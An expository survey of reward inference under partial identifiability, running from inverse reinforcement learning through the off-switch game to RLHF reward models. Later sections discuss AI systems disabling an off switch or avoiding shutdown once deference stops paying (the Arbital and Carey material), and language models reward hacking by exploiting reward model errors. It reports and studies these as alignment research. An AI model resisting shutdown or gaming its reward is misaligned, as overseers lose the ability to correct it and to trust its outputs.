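The standard models assume *exponential discounting*, with the same discount factor at every step. Psychologists have found that *hyperbolic discounting* usually describes people better. It gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight of

$$d(t) = \frac{1}{1 + kt},$$

where $k$ is a positive number. The weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the consequences with a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has −16 and enjoying the benefits has 30. Going home, with or without a membership, has a reward of 0. With $k = 1$, the full plan is worth

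$$-1 - \tfrac{16}{2} + \tfrac{30}{3} = 1$$

at the start. But once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth $-16 + \tfrac{30}{2} = -1$, so she would rather go home. Only exponential discounting never leads to such reversals.

Knowing how a person discounts is therefore not enough to predict what she will do. A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A *naïve* person buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees that she would go home, so she never buys the membership. An observer who assumed that the naïve person was optimal, with exponential discounting, would have to conclude that she finds buying a membership rewarding in itself.

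Even an observer who knows exactly how a person discounts and plans may not be able to tell what would be good for her in the long run. Suppose we raise the reward for buying the gym membership by 15, and lower the rewards for exercising and for going home from the gym by 30. At the start, the changes cancel, because hyperbolic discounting halves the later loss of 30. At the gym, both options get worse by the same amount. Her behaviour therefore stays the same whether she is resolute, naïve or sophisticated.

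Now suppose a coach wants to help her do what she would choose with exponential discounting and a factor of 0.9. Under the original rewards, buying the membership and exercising is worth

$$-1 - 0.9 \times 16 + 0.81 \times 30 = 8.9.$$

Under the changed rewards, it is worth −3.1, and she should stay at home. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in almost any environment where every run ends within a fixed number of steps, whenever the two kinds of discounting give different weights to the next step relative to the present one. For every reward, there is then another that produces the same behaviour under the person's own discounting but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting.

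### Options that the person never considered

An observer can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper, larger packet will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

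In the garden, the man may never have noticed path B. If so, his walks are no evidence of how he values the flowers, and $w$ could be −5, which would make path B worth 12 to him. An observer who assumes that he rejected path B infers that $w \geq -1$. A robot that keeps to path A has no regret under any reward in that set, but if $w$ is −5, the man loses 4.

Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in simulations on four 20-by-20 grids with a goal and patches of lava. A simulated person picked the best route from one set, and a robot interpreted her choice as if she had chosen from another. The median regret was zero for every type of error, so the robot often chose an equally good route anyway. By far the worst results came when the best route was only in the robot's set and the person's set also included routes missing from the robot's. The average regret in that case was 2.06 and the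 highest was 24.7.

In one such case, the person could choose only between two poor routes, and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed she could also have taken shorter routes with less lava and had rejected them. It therefore inferred that she wanted to walk a long way and touch as much lava as possible, when she wanted the opposite.

Some errors about which options the person had cancel out on average. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two sets of options, and the robot is equally likely to mistake the first set for the second or the second for the first. If one mistake does harm, the other does an equal amount of good. Harm and good here are relative to a robot that knows the correct set, so the result doesn't show that either robot acts well by the person's true reward.

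Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err on the side of assuming too many options, because this makes the worst kind of error less likely. This can also mislead, as in the peanut example, where the robot assumed one option too many. In the simulations, errors of that type led to an average regret of 0.23, far less than the worst type did. But Freedman and colleagues generated most of their choice sets at random, whereas real people overlook options for systematic reasons.

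### Mistaken beliefs about what happened

People who rate an AI system's behaviour may misunderstand what they are rating. In an early experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and they sometimes gave it a good rating when the hand was merely in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating such a rating as a judgement of what the evaluator believes happened. If she thought the hand had grasped the ball, her rating shows that she values grasping.

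In their model, an evaluator's rating is a weighted sum of the features she believes are present, such as "the hand grasped the ball", and the weights are her values. An observer who knows her beliefs can infer the weights from her ratings, but several sets of weights may fit. Suppose the camera is placed so that every hand near the ball appears to be grasping it. The evaluator then believes either that the hand is near the ball and grasping it, or that it is doing neither. If she rates the first case 10 and the second 0, the weights for being near the ball and for grasping it must add up to 10, but the split between them remains unknown. Her rating of a video from the side, in which she can see a nearby hand that is not grasping, would determine the split.

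Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator has believed she was seeing. The observer has to know what her beliefs are, but they need not be true.

Nobody has a complete list of the features a person cares about, let alone the person's beliefs about them. Lang and Forré therefore allow the observer to use a richer model, as long as it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the correct model allows. If the ratings determine the values in the richer model, the inferred values are still correct. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, but have not tested this. A richer model has more unknown weights, so it needs more varied ratings to remove the ambiguity.

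## Deciding with the whole set of rewards

Sometimes a planner has to act while many rewards still fit the observed behaviour and more varied observations are unavailable. It can then keep the whole feasible set and look for an action that does reasonably well under every reward in it.

In the earlier example, the robot has to choose a path for the man after the gate closes. Path A takes five steps and has a return of 5. Path B, through the flowerbed, has a return of $7 - w$, so it is better if $w$ is below 2. The man's earlier walks show that $w \geq -1$. The analyst also assumes that $w$ is at most 50.

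If the robot uses an arbitrary value from this range, its choice of path is arbitrary too, since it goes through the flowers if $w = 0$ and round them if $w = 50$. The *worst-case rule* picks the path whose largest possible regret is smallest. Path A's largest regret is 3, which occurs if the man slightly enjoys the flowers ($w = -1$). Path B's is 48, which occurs if $w = 50$, so the robot takes path A. The *average rule* also needs probabilities. If all values of $w$ in the range are equally likely, path B has an average return of −17.5, and the robot again takes path A.

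If the analyst instead assumes that $w$ is at most 3, both rules choose path B:

| Range of $w$ | Largest regret of A | Largest regret of B | Return of A | Average return of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 50 | 3 | 48 | 5 | −17.5 |
| −1 to 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Both rules switch paths when the upper limit passes 5. The analyst can learn nothing about that limit from the man's walks, so whether the robot treads on the flowers depends on what they assume it to be.

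The rules agree here because the average rule treats all values as equally likely. If there were a 97% chance that $w = 0$ and a 3% chance that $w = 50$, the mean would be 1.5 and the average rule would select path B. The worst-case rule doesn't use these probabilities and selects path A. Randomising can slightly improve the worst-case result. When $w$ is at most 3, taking path A one time in four lowers the largest average regret from 1 to 0.75.

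### Reporting the largest possible loss

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn the worst-case rule into a general method. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the feasible set, let $x$ be whatever someone has to choose, and let $L(R, x)$ be the loss from choosing $x$ if $R$ is the true reward. The choice could be a policy, with regret as the loss, or an estimate, with its error as the loss. The method picks

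$$\hat{x} \in \arg\min_x \max_{R \in \mathcal{F}} L(R, x)$$

and reports the largest loss that $\hat{x}$ could have. Lazzati and Metelli call this number the *uninformativeness* of the data for the intended use. If it is too large, one must collect more data or accept a weaker guarantee. They complain that most existing methods draw an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and give no estimate of what the draw might cost.

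The reported loss also refines the test of Skalse and colleagues, under which a use fails if any two rewards in the set require different answers. Suppose only two rewards fit, and there are three possible actions. The first reward gives them 1, 0 and 0, and the second gives them 0.99, 1 and 0. The two rewards have different best actions, so the use fails the test. But the first action loses at most 0.01, which few people would mind.

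Finding $\hat{x}$ can be difficult, and Lazzati and Metelli offer an efficient algorithm, Rob-ReL, for one kind of question: how much better is one policy than another by a person's own reward? The data can include demonstrations that fall short of the best possible by at most a known amount, and comparisons between runs or between policies. Each piece of data rules out some rewards, and the rest form a convex set. Rob-ReL searches this set for the smallest difference in return between the two policies, $m$, and the largest, $M$. The best answer is then the midpoint, and its largest possible error is half the width of the range:

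$$\hat{x} = \frac{M + m}{2}, \qquad \text{largest error} = \frac{M - m}{2}.$$

In the experiment, a simulated person called Alice cares about three items on a three-lane road, and values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The task is to estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback leave a set of rewards for which the difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL's estimate is 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82. Using an arbitrary reward from the set could give an error as large as 1.64, if that reward's difference lay at one end of the range and the true difference at the other.

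The answer of 0.2 was only 0.19 from the truth, but the reported 0.82 is more useful to someone who doesn't know the truth. The range includes zero, so we can't even tell from the feedback which way of driving Alice prefers, and a single estimate of 0.2 would not have shown this.

### When the best single reward does not fit the data

Sometimes a planner has to pass on a single reward, perhaps because nobody knows yet what it will be used for. The worst-case rule then picks the reward that minimises the largest distance to any member of the feasible set. This reward is called the *Chebyshev centre*, and it can lie outside the set.

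Suppose a cook knows that a guest rates either fish at 1 and meat at 0 or the reverse, and rates pasta at 0.5 in both cases. Serving fish or meat could lose 1 compared with serving the guest's favourite, while serving pasta always loses 0.5. If the cook has to leave a single list of ratings for an assistant who will serve the top dish, the safest list puts pasta first. The cook knows this list is false, because neither of the guest's possible lists ranks pasta above both other dishes, and no weighted average of the two does either.

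The same thing can happen when the loss is the distance between two rewards. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with three reward values, where the feasible set is the solid with corners at $(1,1,1)$, $(-1,1,1)$, $(1,-1,1)$ and $(1,1,-1)$. If distance is the largest difference in any one value, the centre is $(0,0,0)$, which is at a distance of 1 from every corner. The centre lies outside the set, because the values of every reward in the set add up to at least 1.

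For a loss that behaves like an ordinary distance, Lazzati and Metelli prove that choosing the centre can reduce the worst-case error by at most half. The improvement can be much larger for regret, which does not behave like an ordinary distance. For example, the all-zero reward fits any optimal policy, but a planner that uses it can have large regret. In the same environment, a reward that makes the observed policy the only optimal one eliminates that regret.

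### Averaging over the set

The average rule has a convenient property, which *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* proves for policies in a new environment. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$, and let $\bar{R}$ be the mean reward. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_R\Big[\max_{\pi'} J_R(\pi') - J_R(\pi)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_R\Big[\max_{\pi'} J_R(\pi')\Big] - J_{\bar{R}}(\pi).$$

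The first term on the right does not depend on the chosen policy. The second term uses $\bar{R}$ because return is a weighted sum of rewards, so averaging the returns gives the return of the average reward. The policy with the lowest average regret is therefore the best policy for $\bar{R}$. In the garden, a robot that thinks $w$ is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 3 can plan with $w = 1$.

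The mean depends on the probabilities, and there may be no neutral way to choose them. Ramachandran and Amir suggested treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. This favours some policies over others, even though it seems uninformative. Suppose a woman can stay in one room or move permanently to a second room, where she can choose between two pastimes. She is very patient, so only the rewards that continue for ever matter to her. She stays if the reward for staying is higher than the reward for either pastime. If the three rewards are independent and follow Ramachandran and Amir's suggestion, the chance that she stays is one in three and the chance that she moves is two in three.

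She has four fixed policies, because she can stay or move, and would choose one pastime or the other if she were in the second room. Staying and preferring the first pastime is optimal in a region of volume 8/3 out of a total of 16, whereas an equal division would give it 4. The prior therefore implies a prediction about what she will do before anyone has watched her. One could defend this prediction, since a room with more to do is more likely to contain something she enjoys. But it is a substantive belief, and an analyst might not realise that the cube implies it.

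The centroid paper instead limits the values of states and the shortfalls of actions, and treats all rewards within those limits as equally likely. Every policy the expert might show then gets the same weight. (For the two noisy models, this applies to policies that give each action more than some minimum probability.) The mean of the rewards that fit, also called their *centroid*, has a simple formula for each behavioural model, up to scale and an added constant:

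| Behavioural model | Mean reward for action $a$ in state $s$ |
|---|---|
| Exact optimality | 1 if the expert takes $a$, 0 otherwise |
| Maximum causal entropy | $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ |
| Boltzmann rationality | $\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \max_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)$ |

The first formula applies to states the expert visits. The other two assume the expert can reach every state. The formulas are simple because the free numbers $V(s)$ in the feasible set range equally far above and below zero. They therefore cancel in the average, leaving only the part of the reward that the behaviour determines.

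The entropy formula is the log-policy reward, which can now be justified as an average. The formula for exact optimality rewards doing whatever the expert does, like one of the unhelpful candidates that Cao and colleagues mentioned. For the Boltzmann-rational commuter, the mean reward happens to be that of the woman who dislikes the direct train. Planning with the mean reward is always safe in the original environment if the behavioural model is right, but on the new timetable it gives bad advice to a commuter who wants to save time.

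Simulations in the same paper show a similar tendency. An expert moved around a 10-by-10 grid using four arrow actions and one for staying put. The planner then had to act in a grid where every arrow moved it the opposite way. It tended to repeat the expert's actions, choosing "right" where the expert had chosen "right", although this now moved it left. It behaved much like a policy designed to copy the expert's actions as often as possible.

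Whether the expert would have wanted this depends on her reward. If she takes corridor $a_1$ for its windows, she would want to keep taking it after the builders swap the rooms, but if she takes it to reach room $x$, she would want to switch. The mean reward gives credit for taking $a_1$, so it serves her well in the first case and badly in the second. Averaging over every reward that fits has, in effect, turned the inferred reward back into a policy to copy, and people hoped to infer rewards because policies transfer badly.

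The new prior is also neutral only in the environment where the expert acted, and may favour some policies in other environments. The paper presents it as a mathematical device for choosing a policy and does not claim that real rewards follow it. The formulas are quick to compute, but so far they apply only where one can list all the states and actions.

### Bounds, caution and computation

Without an upper limit on $w$, the worst-case rule still works in the garden, because path A's regret never exceeds 3. But the centroid paper gives an example in which every policy has unlimited regret under some reward that fits, so the worst-case rule cannot choose between policies until someone limits the size of the rewards.

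The commuter's new timetable raises the same problem. Suppose her behaviour shows that she preferred changing trains by 0.48 on the old timetable. Let $i$ be the reward for the onward trip after a caught connection and $l$ the reward after a missed one, and assume that these do not depend on the timetable. When the chance of catching the connection falls from 0.8 to 0.5, her preference for changing becomes

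$$0.48 + 0.9 \times 0.3\,(l - i) = 0.48 + 0.27\,(l - i).$$

If $i$ and $l$ could take any value, so could this preference. If all rewards lie between −6 and 6, it lies between −2.76 and 3.72. Advising her to change trains could then leave her worse off by up to 2.76, and advising her to take the direct train by up to 3.72, so under the worst-case rule the advice is to keep changing.

If we also assume that she does not enjoy the onward trip *more* after missing her connection, so that $l \leq i$, her preference for changing is at most 0.48 and the rule switches to the direct train. The assumption that reverses the advice comes from common sense about missed trains, not from her behaviour. An analyst who uses the worst-case rule has to defend such assumptions as carefully as one who picks a single reward.

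The rule can also be very cautious. If $w$ is at most 50, the robot takes path A as long as that path has no more than 27 steps. A man who does not care about flowers would lose 24 on the 27-step path. The average rule with equal probabilities makes the same choice in this example, so the caution comes from the range as much as from the rule. A robot that maximised its worst-case *return*, instead of minimising its worst-case regret, would accept up to 52 steps.

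Computation is another reason to prefer the average. Once a planner has the mean reward, it can use any ordinary planning algorithm. To apply the worst-case rule, it must find the worst reward for each policy, which is generally hard because there may be many local maxima to check. Rob-ReL avoids this because it considers two fixed policies, so it can find both ends of the range by convex optimisation.

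### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer who writes down a reward function also leaves many alternatives open. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests her reward on maps that contain only grass, dirt and the target. The robot later encounters lava and drives through it because her reward doesn't penalise it.

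Their remedy is for the robot to treat the written reward as an observation about what the designer wants. They assume that she is likely to write a reward to the extent that it leads to good behaviour, by her true reward, in the environment she had in mind:

$$P(\text{written reward} \mid R^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta \times \text{average true return of the behaviour it produces there}\big).$$

Her maps had no lava, so rewards that penalise lava would have produced the same behaviour there as the one she wrote, and the robot treats them as plausible too. In one of the approximations used by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot works out what it would have done on the test maps with the written reward, then runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if a person had demonstrated that behaviour. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds that the possible true rewards need not come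 from the same set as the rewards the designer could have written, which matters if she had no way to describe lava.

Planning with the mean of these rewards would ignore the uncertainty about lava, so the robot samples several rewards and plans for the worst case among them. In simulations, it reliably avoided lava when it had a sensor for each type of terrain. It also handled cases where two sensors that had always agreed on the test maps later gave different readings for the same square. A robot that followed the reward exactly as written went to squares that only one sensor identified as the target, while the cautious robot went to the real target, where both sensors agreed.

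In a harder test, the robot received 50 raw measurements per square and had no sensor for lava. It still avoided the lava in most runs when the designer's reward used the raw measurements directly. All the methods did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to sort squares into grass, dirt and target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out a subtle flaw in planning for the worst return, which is that the choice depends on the zero point used for each reward. In the garden, suppose $w$ is between −1 and 3, and measure every return relative to path B. Path B then scores 0 under every reward, while path A scores $5 - (7 - w) = w - 2$, which could be as low as −3, so the robot chooses path B. If returns are measured relative to path A instead, path A scores 0 and path B scores $2 - w$, which could be as low as −1, so the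 robot again chooses the reference path, now path A.

Regret avoids the problem because it compares each path with the best path under the same reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead tested several reference points. The average behaviour on the designer's original maps worked best, probably because the new maps were similar and the robot could usually still behave in much the same way.

They also acknowledge that a cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would steer round an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as round lava. The method requires the robot to solve many planning problems, and it can work well only if the robot considers a reward close to the true one. They expect the robot will need to ask the designer questions when it meets something new.

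### What the mean reward cannot show

To decide whether to ask, a robot needs to know more than the mean reward. Suppose that it can ask the man about the flowers before choosing between the five-step path A and path B. If $w$ is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 3, there is a three-in-four chance that it is below 2. The robot will then take path B, with an average return of 6.5. Otherwise it will take path A, with a return of 5. Asking first gives an average of

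$$0.75 \times 6.5 + 0.25 \times 5 = 6.125,$$

compared with 6 for taking path B without asking. The answer is therefore worth 0.125. Other beliefs with the same mean give very different results:

| What the robot believes about $w$ | Mean of $w$ | Return without asking | Return after asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is certainly 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| It is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 3 | 1 | 6 | 6.125 | 0.125 |
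| It is 0 with 98% probability and 50 with 2% | 1 | 6 | 6.96 | 0.96 |

A robot that has to act at once and maximises only average return can work from a single reward, because it should take path B in all three cases. But if an engineer stores only "$w = 1$", the robot loses the information it needs to decide when to ask, or when to avoid a path that carries a small chance of something terrible.

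A question can be worth less when the robot is more uncertain. If $w$ is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 50, the robot would take path A if it didn't ask, and an answer has only a 6% chance of changing its choice. Asking is worth about 0.09. If the penalty for bothering the man were 0.1, the robot should ask when the range ends at 3 but not when it ends at 50.

### Leaving the decision to a person

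The robot does not need to learn the exact value of $w$. It could tell the man that it intends to take path B, then give him a chance to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to study whether a machine would let people switch it off.

In their model, a robot can take an action worth $U$ to a person, switch itself off for a return of 0, or propose the action and wait. The robot is uncertain about $U$, but the person knows it and allows the action only if $U \geq 0$. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

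$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0).$$

This is never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks $U$ could be either above or below zero. A robot that is certain of $U$ gains nothing by waiting. If it also thinks the person might make a mistake, it does better to disable the switch.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an example from Stuart Russell in which a digital assistant decides whether to book a hotel for Alice. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that she says yes, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. This result is a case of a more general theorem that I. J. Good proved in 1967. It states that free information never makes a decision worse on average for an agent that maximises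 expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent can replace its uncertainty about the reward with the mean reward only if it cannot learn anything more about the reward. An off switch breaks that condition, because a person who reaches for it reveals something about what she wants.

The person also has to be a good judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they show that

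$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[p'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(\text{the person overrules the robot}).$$

Here $p(U)$ is the probability that the person allows the action and $p'(U)$ is its slope. The first term is large if the robot is uncertain and the person's choice depends strongly on $U$. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. A robot made as uncertain as possible would be of little use, so designers cannot solve the problem that way. In the simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from.

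Even a small chance of misunderstanding can make asking worse than acting at once. Neth considers a hotel whose value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if the assistant always hears her correctly. But if it mishears "yes" as "no", or the reverse, more than about 1.2% of the time, asking and obeying what it hears is worth less than 40. An assistant that used her answer only as evidence would then book the hotel even after hearing "no", because the chance that it had misheard would make booking better on average than not booking.

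Neth adds that Good's assumptions may not hold. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, including the chance of being misled, sometimes refuse free information. Correct updating is too hard to compute in general, so a sensible agent may doubt that it will use the information properly. These points limit the guarantee, but asking still has an advantage in ordinary cases. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are imperfect judges, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what they want, and warns against building AI systems on models that leave out this uncertainty.

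### When asking stops being worthwhile

A robot that defers in order to learn has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can. If the man stops it from taking path B, it knows that $w$ is above 2 and doesn't need to ask again while path A stays five steps long. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, argues that this defeats the purpose of using uncertainty to keep AI systems under human control.

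The argument has two parts. First, an AI system that has gathered all the evidence it can will treat any remaining uncertainty as permanent. It will then maximise the probability-weighted average of the rewards that still fit, which is the same as pursuing a single fixed reward. Second, a capable system can foresee this, so it may prefer to avoid being shut down now, study people until it has learned what it can, and act on the result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted a related limitation of their model, in which the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch and use those instead.

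In new situations, asking people questions can stay useful for longer than the argument suggests. Knowing that $w$ is above 2 does not determine what the robot should do when path A takes 40 steps, and people may know things about a new situation that no amount of earlier behaviour could reveal. But each answer narrows the range, and a system that can predict the answers has no reason to wait for them.

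When the system stops asking people what they want, the danger is that it has become confident of something false. If it has learned what they want, little is lost, and Arbital accepts that a method which reliably led to that result would make deference much less important. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which programmers' errors in specifying the possible rewards remove the system's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

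This can happen in the garden. Suppose the true $w$ is 50, but the robot's designer assumed that $w$ was at most 1.5. Path B is then best under every reward the robot considers, so the worst-case and average rules both choose it, and asking appears to have no value. If the man shouted at the robot to stop, it could only conclude that he was making a mistake.

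## Reward models and recovered objectives in language models

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, also infer a reward and then act on it. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers ask people which of two answers to the same prompt is better. They then fit a *reward model*, a neural network that scores each answer, to these judgements and train the language model to produce answers with high scores. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

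### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain the procedure in statistical terms. The standard model of people's comparisons is the *Bradley-Terry* formula. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

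This is Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$, applied to a choice between two answers. Developers look for the reward model that makes the recorded preferences most probable. For example, if 73% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the best fit gives A a score 1 higher than B's.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding any function of the prompt, $f(x)$, to every score changes no probability. Scores of 1 for A and 0 for B give the same probabilities as scores of 101 and 100. The noisy comparisons of runs discussed earlier determine the reward except for shaping with a potential that is equal at every starting state. Here people compare only answers to the same prompt, so the added amount can also differ from prompt to prompt.

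This does not matter for choosing among answers to one prompt. Developers usually train the language model to maximise its average score minus a penalty for drifting away from a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is typically the same model before this stage of training. The best policy is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

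where $\beta$ is now the weight of the penalty. Adding $f(x)$ to the scores multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$ by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, so the policy stays the same. It is constant on every fibre, and any reward that differs only by a function of the prompt will do.

Comparing scores across prompts is not safe. Suppose a company lets its chatbot answer a question only if the best answer scores above zero. The arbitrary amount $f(x)$ would then determine which questions the chatbot refuses.

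### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use this freedom to avoid fitting a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so we can drop it. The remaining reward is written entirely in terms of the language model's probabilities. Putting it into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that developers can use to train the language model directly on people's comparisons.

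Dropping the last term is a selection rule. It picks the one reward in each class for which $Z(x) = 1$ for every prompt. Which reward that is depends on the reference model. Suppose that A and B are the only possible answers, $\beta = 1$ and A should score 1 more than B:

| Reference model | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B equally likely | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| A has a probability of 90% | 0.07 | −0.93 |
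| None | −0.31 | −1.31 |

The last row again uses the log-policy reward, $r = \beta \log \pi(y \mid x)$, which *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) derives for training without a reference model.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, as long as the reference model gives every answer some chance, each class of equivalent rewards has a member of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Direct preference optimisation can therefore represent any preferences that the Bradley-Terry formula can, and with unlimited comparisons covering all answers, it leads to the same policy as fitting a reward and then maximising it. The theorem assumes that people's choices follow the formula, and it does not cover how well the method does with limited data. In an early test on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the method's summaries to human-written ones 61%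 of the time, compared with 57% for the usual two-stage procedure.

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *From r to Q* (2024) treats each token as an action and shows that rewards differing by potential shaping are then equivalent. Adding 5 to the score of an answer's first token and subtracting 5 from that of the second leaves the total the same, so comparisons of whole answers cannot show which token deserves the credit. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) groups token scores that differ only by a function of the text so far, and proves that each group has exactly one member of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

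### Answers that nobody compared

A more serious ambiguity concerns answers unlike any that people have compared. Two reward models might both score A above B, while one gives a third answer, C, a score of −5 and the other a score of 5. If nobody has compared C with anything, the data cannot show which model is right.

Optimisation makes such disagreements matter because it searches for high scores. One simple method, *best-of-n*, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but scores higher than any good answer. Best-of-16 would return a bad answer 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 would return one 63% of the time. When a language model gets high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model, researchers call it *reward hacking* or *overoptimisation*.

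Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models disagree. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times to get 25 reward models for each size and task. The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. On summaries of Reddit posts, the smallest ones averaged 65.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Training a language model to maximise one reward model's scores made the reward models disagree more.

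One remedy is to keep several reward models, called an *ensemble*. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with a large reward model standing in for people. It labelled pairs of answers, and in some experiments the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then trained ensembles of five smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and compared three ways of combining the scores:

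- the mean, which is a version of the average rule
- the lowest score, which is a worst-case rule
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

With best-of-n and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, all three rules improved the final result, measured by the large model's scores, by up to about 30% over a single reward model, or 75% with flipped labels. The two cautious rules avoided overoptimisation, but with flipped labels the mean did not, because one model that scores an answer far too high can raise the average. When Coste and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of best-of-n, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for drifting from the original model to avoid overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

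Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using comparisons made by people. Their ensembles did better than single models, especially when the members had different pretraining, but reward hacking continued whenever all the members made the same mistake. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Five networks trained on the same data in much the same way are a narrow sample of the rewards that fit, so their agreement is weak evidence that a score is right.

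People's comparisons don't fix a reward model's zero point. This is harmless when one model is used alone, but not in an ensemble that judges each answer by its lowest score. As in planning for the worst return, the choice then depends on each model's zero point. If one model scores every answer lower than the others do, its scores alone determine which answer is chosen. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. Some such convention is necessary, but the comparisons provide no reason to prefer this one.

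### Sparse rewards and anchors

A more recent approach builds caution into a single reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) score each answer as a weighted sum of its features. The feature values and weights are all non-negative, and the weights are the same for every answer. Their prior favours feature values and weights close to zero, so only a few features affect any score. They hope this will remove misleading features, such as length.

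With 40,000 training comparisons, their model was more accurate than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on two tests from other sources, scoring 83.6% against 70.3% on one and 75.2% against 69.1% on the other. An ensemble scored 72.2% and 71.1%. On a test in which the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

The benefits for the language models trained on these scores are less clear. Across the eight benchmarks that Duan and colleagues list, one language model's average score rises from 67.5% to 75.0%, with nearly all of the gain coming from two benchmarks, and another's rises from 62.1% to 62.3%. The gains they report, 12.2 and 6.6 points, do not match these individual results. Their prior is still a selection rule, and it helps to the extent that the features it removes are irrelevant to what people want.

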